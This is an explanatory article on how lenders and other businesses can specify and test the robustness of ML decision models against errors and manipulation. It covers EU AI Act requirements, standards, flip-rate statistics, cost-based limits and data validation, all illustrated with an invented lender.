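# Robustness requirements for AI systems in business decisions: preventing errors and resisting manipulation

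## What robustness means and how error differs from manipulation

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep its behaviour within stated limits when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. It matters to any business that uses a model to inform decisions on loans, hiring, payments or prices. Such a model can give a wrong output through unintended error, for example because a data feed broke or economic conditions changed, or through manipulation, when somebody deliberately causes it.

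To train a machine-learning model, an algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a rule that connects the facts of each case to what happened. The model then takes the facts of a new case (the input) and returns a prediction (the output). To turn that prediction into a decision, the business has to choose a decision threshold, the value at which a yes becomes a no.

In this invented example, a lender has trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, on its past loans. One question is whether the applicant's existing debts exceed €12,000. Each path through the questions ends in a group of past borrowers, and the share of that group who failed to repay becomes the predicted risk for any new applicant with the same answers. The lender approves applicants whose predicted risk is below 8%. Suppose the debt question alone separates a group with a 6.5% default rate from a higher-debt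 group with a 9.1% rate. The lender then refuses an applicant with debts of €12,100 but approves applicants with €3,000 and €11,900, giving both the same predicted risk.

### Robust to what, and by how much

Calling this model "robust" without saying more would tell the lender very little. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness as a relation between two things: a target, which ought to stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. The target is robust to the modifier if interventions on the modifier, within a stated domain of changes, move the target by no more than a stated tolerance. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain, α for the tolerance and d for a measure of distance. The condition is then:

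d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α, for every m in D.

The lender could take the decision on an application as its target and the reported monthly income as its modifier. The domain might be changes of up to €50 either way, and the tolerance might be no change in the decision. Anyone can check the resulting robustness claim or dispute it, for instance because a €50 range is too narrow for people with irregular pay.

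Freiesleben and Grote's definition applies "for every" change in the domain, so a single change that flips the decision is enough to break the robustness claim, however improbable that change is. The choice of target matters just as much. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) restate the definition with predictive performance as the target, which changes within the domain must not push below a permitted level. Performance is measured over many cases, so it can hold steady while individual decisions change. If a new data format flips 200 decisions in 10,000, half of them from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 200 people receive a different decision.

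Accuracy on ordinary test data is different from robustness. Developers usually hold some past cases back from training and check the model's predictions on them. The resulting score shows how the model does on cases that resemble its training data, but not how it will do under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data it receives in use. Freiesleben and Grote consider a good score on held-back data necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They cite a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists in development but could not grade many of the photographs in a 2020 field study in Thailand, because the lighting in the clinics was poor. Stability alone is not enough either, since the lender could refuse everybody and no change to any form would ever flip a decision.

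### Sorting failures by intent and by time

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint effort of Microsoft and Harvard, lists intentional and unintentional failures side by side because earlier taxonomies had mostly covered one or the other. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by stage, training or deployment. Combining intent with stage gives four cells, filled here with examples from the invented lender.

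| | Before or during training | At the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Unintended** | A database fault records missing debts as zero, so people without debts look riskier than they are | A partner website starts sending yearly income in the field for monthly income |
| **Deliberate** | A loan broker plants false repayment records in data that the lender buys (poisoning) | An applicant leaves a debt off the form to get under the 8% limit (evasion) |

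A recession would belong in the same cell as the misplaced income figure, because the model stays the same while the world moves away from its training data. Some attacks belong in two cells, such as what Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later submits an input containing that pattern. Siva Kumar and colleagues defined the unintended row more narrowly than the table does, counting only outcomes that are formally correct but unsafe, which would leave out plain software faults. The wider definition is more useful to a lender, because an applicant refused because of a bug is no better off than one refused because of another kind of error.

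### Why intent changes the engineering

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compared the design of security protocols to programming a machine that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Ordinary reliability work deals with Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, added that the adversary makes things fail repeatedly, which changes how the risk is calculated.

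Suppose the invented lender refuses an application, but would approve 1% of the small variants that the form accepts (a debt rounded differently, a neighbouring job category, a slightly longer loan). A typing slip picks one variant more or less at random, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the outcome. An applicant who can try 300 independent variants fails only if every one is refused. The probability of that is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the applicant has about a 95% chance of success. Sixty-nine tries are enough for an even chance.

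The 95% figure assumes that the 300 variants are independent. Variants that differ only trivially tend to get the same answer, so 300 of them amount to far fewer independent attempts. On the other hand, an applicant who learns from each answer will do better than one who picks variants at random. The real success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 95%.

The lender can reduce either the share of variants that flip the decision or the number of tries. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.01% lowers the chance of success in 300 tries to about 3%. Keeping the same model but allowing only five tries lowers it to about 5%, and limiting tries is surely cheaper than making the model a hundred times better. But a limit works only if the applicant can't practise elsewhere. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a 2016 attack in which researchers copied a credit-risk model on the BigML platform with 1,150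 queries in under ten minutes. Anyone with such a copy can test variants on it in private without limit.

For accidental errors, a lender can estimate how many decisions will be wrong. If 50,000 applications a year each contained one random slip, and 1% of slips flipped the decision, the lender would expect about 500 wrong decisions a year. It would want to know how often slips occur, what they cost and whether they affect some applicants more than others. But it can't tell from the frequency of accidental errors how likely a determined applicant is to find a change that flips the decision.

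Something close to the case of repeated tries happened at a major European bank. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications there between 2008 and 2010. The bank's rating system used only hard data, and loan officers could not override a refusal, but they could change the entries and score the application again. Their bonus depended on the volume and terms of the loans they made, not on defaults. The system logged 442,255 scoring trials. Officers made more trials on applications that had failed the first time, and the number of trials jumped right at the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the jump moved to the new cut-off.

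One officer entered a €4,000 loan for a customer with liabilities of €23,000, and it was refused. The officer lowered the liabilities to €10,000 and raised the monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, and the loan passed. With liabilities of €19,000 it failed again, so the officer went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. Officers averaged only 1.83 tries per application, presumably because they had a fair idea of which entries affected the rating.

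Extra trials might have been honest corrections, so Berg and colleagues checked whether they predicted defaults. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials was associated with a 10–15% rise in the default rate, after controls for loan, customer and officer. Trials made in quick succession were also associated with more defaults. If the extra trials had only added better information, they should not have predicted more defaults. In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found that manipulation was widespread among officers and estimated that it reduced return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The bank's rating system is old, but the same manipulation can occur in any system with a cut-off if users can resubmit their inputs and have a reason to do so.

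### Measuring chance and measuring attack

Accidents and attackers cause failures in different ways, so one measurement can't cover both. *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) showed this on two small public datasets. A perturbation is a defined change to an input or operating condition, used in a test. For each test case, Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 random perturbations to represent noise and measurement error, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They then measured the distance from each case to the nearest altered input that changed the prediction, a common measure of resistance to attack. The two measures ranked the cases in partly different orders.

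The reason is where the decision boundary lies around each case. One case may be close to the boundary at only a single narrow spot, which random noise seldom hits but an attacker can target directly. Another may be further away but have the boundary curving around it on several sides, so noise can push it across in many directions. The experiments were illustrations that used assumed noise. The sampling method becomes impractical for models with very many inputs, but it can easily handle a loan form with a dozen fields.

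Two later papers, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), also consider both the worst perturbation within a fixed radius and the probability that a prediction survives a random one. According to *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), researchers have never agreed on which of the many measures in use truly represents robustness. This dispute matters less for a lender, which can set both an average-case requirement, a limit on failure over typical changes, and a worst-case requirement, a limit that must hold for the most harmful change permitted. The average-case figure could be a decision flip rate, the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the decision. The *Position Paper* (2026) on decision engines, which are programs that compute a best plan under constraints, recommends a similar combination of an estimated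 probability of success and the smallest change that breaks the plan.

### Cases that blur the line

Some people change their inputs without attacking the system. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which a loan cut-off motivates applicants below it to raise their score. One applicant who has learned which answers score well pays off a credit card and becomes a safer borrower. Another who has learned the same thing moves the debt into a relative's name and stays as risky as before.

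Older theory assumed that all such responses change an applicant's features but not the outcome. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) allow the outcome to change too. For a single score, they prove that the best cut-off for applicants who can improve is at least as strict as the best one for applicants who never react, and no stricter than the best one for applicants who only game the score.

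To apply this loosely to the invented lender, suppose every applicant can easily lower their predicted risk by up to two percentage points. If the changes they make don't affect their actual risk, lowering the limit from 8% to 6% restores the original decisions, but only if everyone between 6% and 8% makes such changes. An honest applicant at 7% who leaves the form alone is refused. If the changes reflect real improvement, the right limit lies somewhere from 6% to 8%. The proof assumes that an applicant who acquires new features also acquires the repayment odds that went with them in the past. That is plausible if the applicant has paid off a debt and false if they have hidden it with a relative, so the lender still has to find out which happened.

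People also adapt to what they believe about a model. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people who expect an AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical. In one experiment with 513 people, those facing an AI rated their approach to a task at 6.00 on a seven-point analytical scale, against 5.59 for those facing a human. A field test with 278 freelancers found a shift in the same direction, though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. These shifts are modest, and they concern how candidates describe themselves in hiring and admissions rather than lending. Still, they are a distribution shift caused by the announcement that a model is in use, without an attacker.

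An error can also turn into an attack without any change to the software. Anderson and Needham report that in banking and utility metering, the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. One prepayment electricity meter protected the value stored on a customer's token but not the tariff code, so fraudsters could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent, which kept a meter running almost for ever. The invented lender's income fault could be exploited in the same way. It makes applicants from the partner website appear twelve times richer than they are. At first this is an error that gets some unsuitable people loans. It becomes manipulation when a broker notices and starts sending weak applicants through that website.

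People can manipulate a system without breaking its access rules. Seven of the eleven kinds of attack that Siva Kumar and colleagues listed break no technical rule on access or authorisation, because the attacker sends queries or data as any user would. The European bank's loan officers were likewise authorised to edit applications.

### Why one system needs both kinds of protection

Guidance on attacks generally doesn't cover accidents, and European law likewise treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements. Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. A lender could follow their taxonomy fully and still have no check for yearly income entered in a monthly field. Checks for accidental errors can likewise miss manipulation. A lender might accept random errors that flip 1% of decisions,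 but at that rate an applicant who can try 300 times will almost always get approved.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training for average performance as accurate but brittle, and training against worst-case changes as robust but overly conservative. An overly conservative lending model would probably refuse sound applicants who are near the limit. It therefore makes more sense to reserve worst-case requirements for the entries that an applicant, broker or employee can easily change, and to hold the rest to limits on how often errors occur.

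The lender will also often see a failure before it knows the cause. A cluster of approvals just under 8% could come from a faulty feed, from coaching by brokers or from its own staff. At the European bank, the official systems kept only the last scoring trial for each application. Only one risk-management archive, which the bank had rarely looked at, held all the trials. Berg and colleagues used it to compare the number of trials with later defaults, and so to tell manipulation from correction.

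## Writing a robustness requirement that can be tested

A lender that wants its model to withstand both accidents and manipulation has to state what the model must do in terms that can be tested. If it lends to people in the European Union, it can start with Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no number for any of them.

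### What European law requires

Paragraph 4 of the article, on robustness, requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly when people or other systems interact with it. One such error is a yearly income entered in the field for monthly income. Providers may use technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs. A lender that retrains its system on its own loans has this problem because it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

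Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, which here means resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Its literal wording excludes the loan officers at the European bank, who were neither unauthorised nor third parties. It would also be hard to call their altered figures an "error" under paragraph 4. A lender can close this gap by writing its requirements to cover any entry that someone could change, regardless of who that person is.

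The business uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, recruiting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and pricing life and health insurance for individuals. Ordinary retail pricing and loans to companies are not on the list, and the entry on credit exempts the detection of financial fraud. The invented lender scores individuals, so its model is high-risk. The provider must comply with Article 15. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, so a lender that trained its own decision tree is a provider.

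The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities, and it left Article 15 unchanged. A private company's system already in service on the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The invented lender could therefore keep running its present tree after December 2027 without meeting Article 15, until it redesigns the model. It is less clear whether retraining the model each year on fresh data counts as a redesign.

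Under the amended Act, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not the robustness part. A lender's system could meet those security conditions and still misread incomes from a partner website.

### Objections to the Act, and the case for general rules

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, object to how Article 15 separates robustness (paragraph 4) from cybersecurity (paragraph 5). The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both intentional and unintentional threats to information systems. The AI Act classifies unintentional threats under robustness and only deliberate ones under cybersecurity. Yet it also accepts a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence of meeting Article 15's cybersecurity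 requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. This suggests that the Cybersecurity Act's wider definition applies. A lender with such a certificate could reasonably be unsure whether its checks on faulty data feeds count as cybersecurity, robustness or both.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act defines neither "consistent" performance nor "lifecycle". Suppose the lender's model gets 91% of its predictions right in the first year and 88% in the third, after a recession. Or suppose it stays at 90% overall but gets worse for self-employed people. The lender can't tell from Article 15 whether the model has performed consistently in either case. The overlap with the Cybersecurity Act mostly creates paperwork, because a lender that tests for both accidents and attacks can file the results under either heading. The missing definition of "consistent" is a more serious problem,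 because the lender has to decide what the word means before it can test for it.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) extends the complaint to the standards that are supposed to fill in the details. Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds, and the planned standards apply to all sectors, so the provider has to choose the tests. The paper builds on Freiesleben and Grote's targets and modifiers, and adds that the right tests depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A filter that selects safe videos for children should drop some harmless ones rather than show a harmful one, whereas a shop may accept false alarms to catch most shoplifters, so the two need different metrics as well as different thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues fear that general guidance will leave room for arbitrary choices. A provider could, for example, choose a test that it already knows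 its system will pass. The paper proposes adding standards for particular sectors and a shared, regularly updated collection of tests.

There is still a good case for general rules. The Act covers medical devices, exam grading and loans, and no single flip rate could suit all three. A number written into law would also become outdated. Tamponi and colleagues accept that the vague wording fits a law meant for every kind of AI system, and they complain mainly about what should come after it. In the impact assessment that Nolte and colleagues quote, the European Commission assumed that businesses would have to make sure their products work anyway, and it wanted the requirements to make substandard operators improve.

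Separating the procedure from the numbers narrows the dispute. A general standard can define what every provider must specify, when to set the limit and what to document, and leave the limit itself to the provider. But this only works if the provider has to justify the limit to somebody who can reject it.

### Where the standards stand

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop the standards for the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers.

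The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard enters into force as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so it won't set a limit on how many of a lender's decisions may flip.

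The standard for paragraph 5, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It arranges its measures by type of attack and covers prevention, detection, response, resolution and control for each. It also has clauses on adversarial testing, on what testers should assume an attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. If a provider can't reasonably use a technique, it may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It also keeps the phrase "unauthorized third parties", so a lender that follows it exactly could still overlook the risk from its own staff.

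CEN-CENELEC sent the draft out for comment (the enquiry stage) on 7 May 2026. In June, the project record listed 12 January 2027 as the publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that skips the final vote after a positive enquiry and leaves any comments for the next version. If CEN-CENELEC applies that measure to this draft, the published text could stay close to it.

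Work on robustness is further behind. Part 2 of prEN 18229, a planned standard on trustworthy AI, used to cover both accuracy and robustness. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, still refers to that joint part in a non-binding guide for providers waiting for the standards. But in July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and showed no part on robustness. The German standards body, DIN, now has a separate project for Part 5, "Robustness". The project's entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date and lists no draft. The rules apply to lenders just under 16 months after that date.

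The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed. Many standards are also behind a paywall, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they are too vague.

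Another European body, ETSI, released a security standard for AI in January 2026. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which run from design to the end of a system's life. The standard covers systems that rely on deep neural networks, so it doesn't cover the lender's decision tree.

The most detailed guidance on testing robustness is in the international ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. Part 1, which Europe adopted as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023*, gives background on existing methods. Part 2, proposed for Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a given property. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, in December 2025. The draft defines robustness as maintaining performance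 "under any circumstances", which no system could do. Its procedure is much more practical, and most of it also works for a decision tree. Developers have to specify the changes that the system should withstand, set a threshold before the assessment, justify it in writing, and test the changes both separately and in meaningful combinations.

### What a requirement has to specify

A testable requirement specifies the system, the behaviour it must preserve, the permitted changes, the metric, the limit and the confidence level. For example, the hypothetical lender might want to know what happens when an application omits the applicant's monthly income.

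The requirement should name a release of the complete system, from the import of the form to the decision at the 8% limit, rather than the decision tree alone. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act regulates whole AI systems, while most research tests models on their own. If an applicant's income is missing, the tree can't use it, so other code has to fill the gap, perhaps with the typical income of past applicants. If two lenders had identical trees but different gap-filling code, missing incomes would change different decisions at each.

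The behaviour to preserve could be the predicted risk, the decision or the accuracy over many cases. The lender chooses the decision, because that is what the applicant receives. It also has to decide how the test treats an incomplete application that the system refers to an employee. ISO/IEC accept handing over to an operator as a way to achieve robustness. If the requirement allows this, the test should check whether the system recognises the cases it ought to hand over. Here the lender requires an automatic decision and counts a referral as a change.

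The lender specifies the permitted change as a blank income field with every other entry intact, because "missing data" is too broad. It also has to identify which applicants' income goes missing. If the fault mainly affects self-employed people who apply through one website, a random sample of all applications would measure performance on the wrong group. If income and employment history tend to be missing together, the lender needs another test for that combination.

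The metric, the decision flip rate, suits changes that the lender can make to an individual application, because the lender can compare the decisions before and after the change. A recession can't be tested this way, because the lender can't observe the same applicant in both normal and recession conditions. For changes of this kind, the ISO/IEC draft compares performance on data from normal conditions with performance on data from changed conditions, and limits the drop between them.

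### The requirement as a formula

The average-case requirement limits how often a typical change flips a decision:

P[ f(c(x)) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε

Here x is an application drawn at random from those the lender expects to receive, and c is a change drawn at random from those it expects to happen, with common changes drawn more often than rare ones. c(x) is the application after the change, and f is the complete system, which returns either approval or refusal. P is the probability over both random draws, and ε is the limit, for example 0.02.

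The worst-case requirement limits how many applications can be flipped by any permitted change at all:

P[ f(c(x)) ≠ f(x) for at least one c in C ] ≤ ω

C is the full set of permitted changes, and ω is the largest allowed share of applications for which at least one change in C flips the decision. P now covers only the random draw of the application, so how often a change occurs no longer matters.

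Average-case and worst-case flip rates can be very different for the same system. If 1,000 applications each have 100 equally likely variants, and exactly one variant of each application flips the decision, the average-case rate is 1%. The worst-case rate is 100%, because someone who knows which variant to use can flip the decision on any application.

A requirement that sets ω to zero and covers every conceivable application would match Freiesleben and Grote's strict definition, in which a single flip breaks the claim. But almost no useful lending model could pass. If income affects the decision at all, a refusal turns into an approval at some income, and an applicant could be €10 below it. The lender can instead accept a small ω, or verify entries and remove them from C, since an applicant can't freely change an income that comes from the tax office. For manipulation, it also makes sense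 to count only refusals that become approvals, because few people would cheat to be refused.

### Testing the missing-income claim

Suppose the lender claims that missing income data changes at most 2% of decisions. To test this, it draws complete applications at random, records the decision on each, deletes the income, runs the application again and compares the two decisions. It doesn't need to know who later repaid, so it can use last week's applications.

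Now suppose the claim is false and the true flip rate is slightly above 2%. Each random case then has a chance of just under 98% of keeping its decision, and the chance that n independent cases all keep theirs is just under 0.98^n. For 148 cases 0.98^n is 5.03%, and for 149 it is 4.93%. If the lender tests 149 cases and sees no flips, it has a result that would turn up less than 5% of the time if the claim were false. In this sense 149 cases support the claim at 95% confidence. For any limit ε and confidence level γ, the number of cases needed without a single flip is:

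n ≥ ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − ε)

A limit of 1% needs 299 cases at 95% confidence, and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995.

Small tests of this kind often reject good systems. If the true flip rate is 1%, half of what the lender allows, the chance of seeing no flips in 149 cases is only 22%, so the lender would reject an acceptable system almost four times out of five. With a larger test, the lender can accept some flips. Suppose it tests 2,000 cases and finds 20 flips, an observed rate of 1%. To get an upper bound, it calculates the true rate at which 20 or fewer flips would occur only 5% of the time. That rate is about 1.45%, which is below 2%, so the result supports the claim. With 2,000 cases, the lender could accept up to 29 flips, and a system with a true rate of 1% would pass about 98% of the time.

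For tests of a known change, the ISO/IEC draft counts a system as robust if the measured failure rate is below the threshold. This rule does not account for chance. If the true flip rate were 2.5% and the lender tested only 100 cases, it would see at most one flip, and so pass the system, about 28% of the time. The requirement therefore needs a confidence level as well as a limit.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from the right group of applicants, and that the lender runs the test once. A team that keeps drawing 149 new cases until it gets a clean result has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, even if the flip rate is just over the limit. The lender should therefore fix the sample size and the pass mark in advance and keep a record of every attempt. If the team uses the failed cases to improve the system, it needs new cases for the next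 test.

### Why random changes cannot establish a worst-case claim

If only one in 10,000 variants of a refused application leads to approval, 300 random tries will usually miss it. The system then passes the test although the worst-case claim is false, and a broker who knows the variant can still use it. More random tries lower the share of variants that could plausibly be harmful and still go undetected, but never to zero. The ISO/IEC draft calls such statistical methods "not sound" because they can find counterexamples but can't guarantee there are none.

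To establish the claim for one application, the lender has to check every permitted change or prove that none of them changes the decision. This can be quite easy with a decision tree, because income affects the result only through the tree's cut-offs. Testing one value in each interval between cut-offs, plus the cut-offs themselves, covers every possible income. The work grows quickly if several entries can change at once.

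Random sampling is still useful for choosing the applications. The lender could draw 149 at random and check every permitted change on each. If no decision flips, it can say with 95% confidence that permitted changes could flip the decision on at most 2% of applications. It could not say this if it had tried only a few random changes on each, or used an attack program that searches for weak spots and sometimes misses them. Even the exhaustive check covers only the changes in C, so the claim doesn't cover tricks the lender never thought of.

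### Setting the limit from costs

The lender still has to justify the 2% limit by comparing the cost of wrong decisions with the cost of avoiding them.

The invented lender earns €400 on each repaid loan and loses €4,600 on each default. At a predicted default risk r, its expected profit on a loan is 400 × (1 − r) − 4,600 × r, or 400 − 5,000r. This is zero at 8%, which is why the lender approves applicants below 8%. If missing income data leads it to refuse an applicant whose risk with the full data is 4%, it gives up an expected profit of €200. If it approves an applicant whose risk is really 16%, it takes on an expected loss of €400.

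Suppose a pilot test shows that two thirds of the flips are wrong refusals and one third are wrong approvals, with average risks of 4% and 16%. An average flip then costs about €267. The lender could avoid these flips by having an employee phone each applicant for the missing figure, at €6 per application. Leaving the decision to the system costs an average of €267 times the flip rate per application, so phoning is cheaper when the flip rate is above 2.25%. A limit of 2% leaves a small margin for errors in the estimates.

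This calculation counts only the lender's own money. A person wrongly refused may have to borrow at a higher rate or may not get a loan at all. If the lender puts that harm at €200, a wrong refusal costs €400 in total, the average flip also costs €400, and the break-even rate falls to 1.5%. The test with 20 flips in 2,000 cases would still narrowly pass. The purpose of the Act is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider that bases its limit on profit alone will have trouble defending it.

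A single average can also hide poor results for one group. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, and missing income data flips 11% of decisions for this group and 1% for everyone else, the overall rate is 2%. Setting a separate limit for each group solves this, but each group needs a large enough sample of its own.

The same method doesn't work for manipulation, because the number of harmful cases isn't fixed. A broker who finds one reliable trick can use it for every client. With 500 clients whose real risk is 16%, the expected loss is €200,000, however rarely the same false entry would occur by honest mistake. To set worst-case limits, the lender should start from the largest loss it could bear and work back to how many applications it can leave exposed, how often people may resubmit and which entries it has to verify.

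### A vague requirement and a usable one

Two testers could examine the same model and honestly disagree about whether it meets the requirement "The model must be robust to missing and manipulated data." The invented lender could replace that requirement with these two.

| | Missing income (average-case) | Understated debts (worst-case) |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Release 12, from the import of the form to the decision at the 8% limit | The same |
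| **Behaviour** | The decision stays the same; a referral to an employee counts as a change | A refusal does not become an approval |
| **Permitted changes** | Monthly income blank, everything else unchanged | Stated debts up to €1,000 too low, combined with any loan length the form accepts |
| **Metric** | Share of applications whose decision changes | Share of refused applications that at least one permitted change would get approved |
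| **Limit** | 2% for self-employed applicants and 2% for all others | 1% |
| **Confidence and test** | 95%: 2,000 random recent applications from each group, with at most 29 flips in either | 95%: 299 random refused applications, every permitted change checked, no flips |

The lender may well fail the worst-case test. Its tree has a cut-off at €12,000 of debt, so anyone it refuses with debts of €12,100 can get approved by leaving out €200. If more than 1% of refused applicants could get approved this way, retraining the tree may only move the cut-off and let other applicants do the same. Checking debts against a credit register would probably help more, because applicants could no longer choose the figure. The lender would then have to replace stated debts with register errors in the list of permitted changes and run the test again on the new release.

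## Removing errors from data and code before deployment

The tests described so far compare a system's decisions before and after a change, so they miss any error that is present both times. For example, the database fault recorded missing debts as zero in the lender's training data. The tree trained on those wrong figures can still pass the missing-income test while misjudging applicants in everyday use.

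The lender should therefore correct its data and code before testing the model, roughly in the order below. If it has attached payments to the wrong loans, for example, most of the wrong labels it finds will result from that mistake. The lender needs further protection against deliberately corrupted data, because whoever planted it will have tried to get it past ordinary checks.

### Units and joins

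If the partner website was already confusing yearly and monthly income when the lender collected its training data, the tree's highest income group would fill up with ordinary earners. Someone who really earns €24,000 a month would then get the predicted risk of people who earn €2,000.

To find such faults, a team can write a schema that describes what each field should contain (its type, its range, how often it may be empty) and have software check each batch of data against it. Google built this into its machine-learning platform, and Breck and colleagues (2019) reported in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that hundreds of its product teams used the system to check several petabytes of data a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Google released an open-source version through its machine-learning library, TensorFlow. Developers who get a warning either fix the data or, if the change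 is legitimate, update the schema (TensorFlow, 2018). The tool can also draft a schema from existing data (TensorFlow, 2018). That saves work, but somebody who knows the business has to review the draft, because a schema based on data that wrongly contains yearly incomes will accept them.

A range check misses some of these errors anyway, because a part-time worker's yearly income of €9,600 is also a believable monthly income for a surgeon. Comparing sources works better, because hardly anything except a unit error would make the median income on one website 12 times that on the others. The lender can then divide every income from that website by 12 for the affected dates. Dividing every suspiciously high income by 12 instead would also reduce the correctly recorded incomes of a few rich applicants.

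A join combines two tables by matching a field they share. If the lender matches loans to payment records by customer number instead of loan number, a customer with three loans and one default can end up with three defaults. The simplest check is to count the rows and defaults before and after the join. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy et al., 2026), a collection of 19 public credit-default datasets from the company zypl.ai, also stores each dataset's expected field names and types, row count, number of defaults and a digital fingerprint of the source file. If a rebuilt table differs in any of these, the software raises an error and keeps nothing. Totals can be correct even when payments are matched to the wrong loans, so the lender should also trace a few dozen loans by hand.

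### Missing and duplicated records

Suppose 1,000 past borrowers had no debts and 4% of them defaulted. Another 250 had debts that the database lost and recorded as zero, and 12% of these borrowers defaulted. In the tree's data, all 1,250 have no debts, and their default rate is 5.6%. That rate overstates the risk of the 1,000 and greatly understates that of the 250. Counting zeros and blanks by source and month will usually reveal such a fault, because their share of the records jumps when the fault begins.

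The best repair is to fetch the lost values again. If that isn't possible, the lender can record them as "unknown" so that the tree can treat unknown debts as a separate group. Many teams fill the gaps with a typical value instead, which assumes that people with missing entries resemble everyone else.

Duplicates give some borrowers too much weight. In a group of 50 borrowers with three defaults, the default rate is 6%. If the data contain two extra copies of one defaulted loan, the tree counts five defaults in 52 loans, or 9.6%, and the lender refuses everyone in the group. Searching for repeated loan numbers finds exact copies. Finding near-copies requires a looser match, for instance on birth date, amount and start date, and a person has to check the results. The lender also has to find the code that produced the copies to keep them from recurring.

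### Wrong labels

A label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted". Suppose 5% of the lender's borrowers default, and the lender wrongly records 2% of the others as defaulters. Out of 1,000 borrowers, 50 default, and 19 of the 950 who repay get the wrong label. The records therefore show 69 defaults, about 28% of which are false. The share is this high, despite the small error rate, because good borrowers far outnumber defaulters.

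The errors also shift the approval limit. A group with a true risk of 7% has a recorded risk of about 8.9%, because 2% of the other 93% have a false default on record. The lender refuses that group, although it would earn an expected €50 on each loan. In effect, the lender's 8% limit on recorded risk is a 6.1% limit on true risk. The damage is worse if the errors concentrate in one group. If transfers from one bank arrive late and the lender therefore records 10% of that bank's good customers as defaulters, customers of that bank with a true risk of 4% appear to have a risk of 13.6%.

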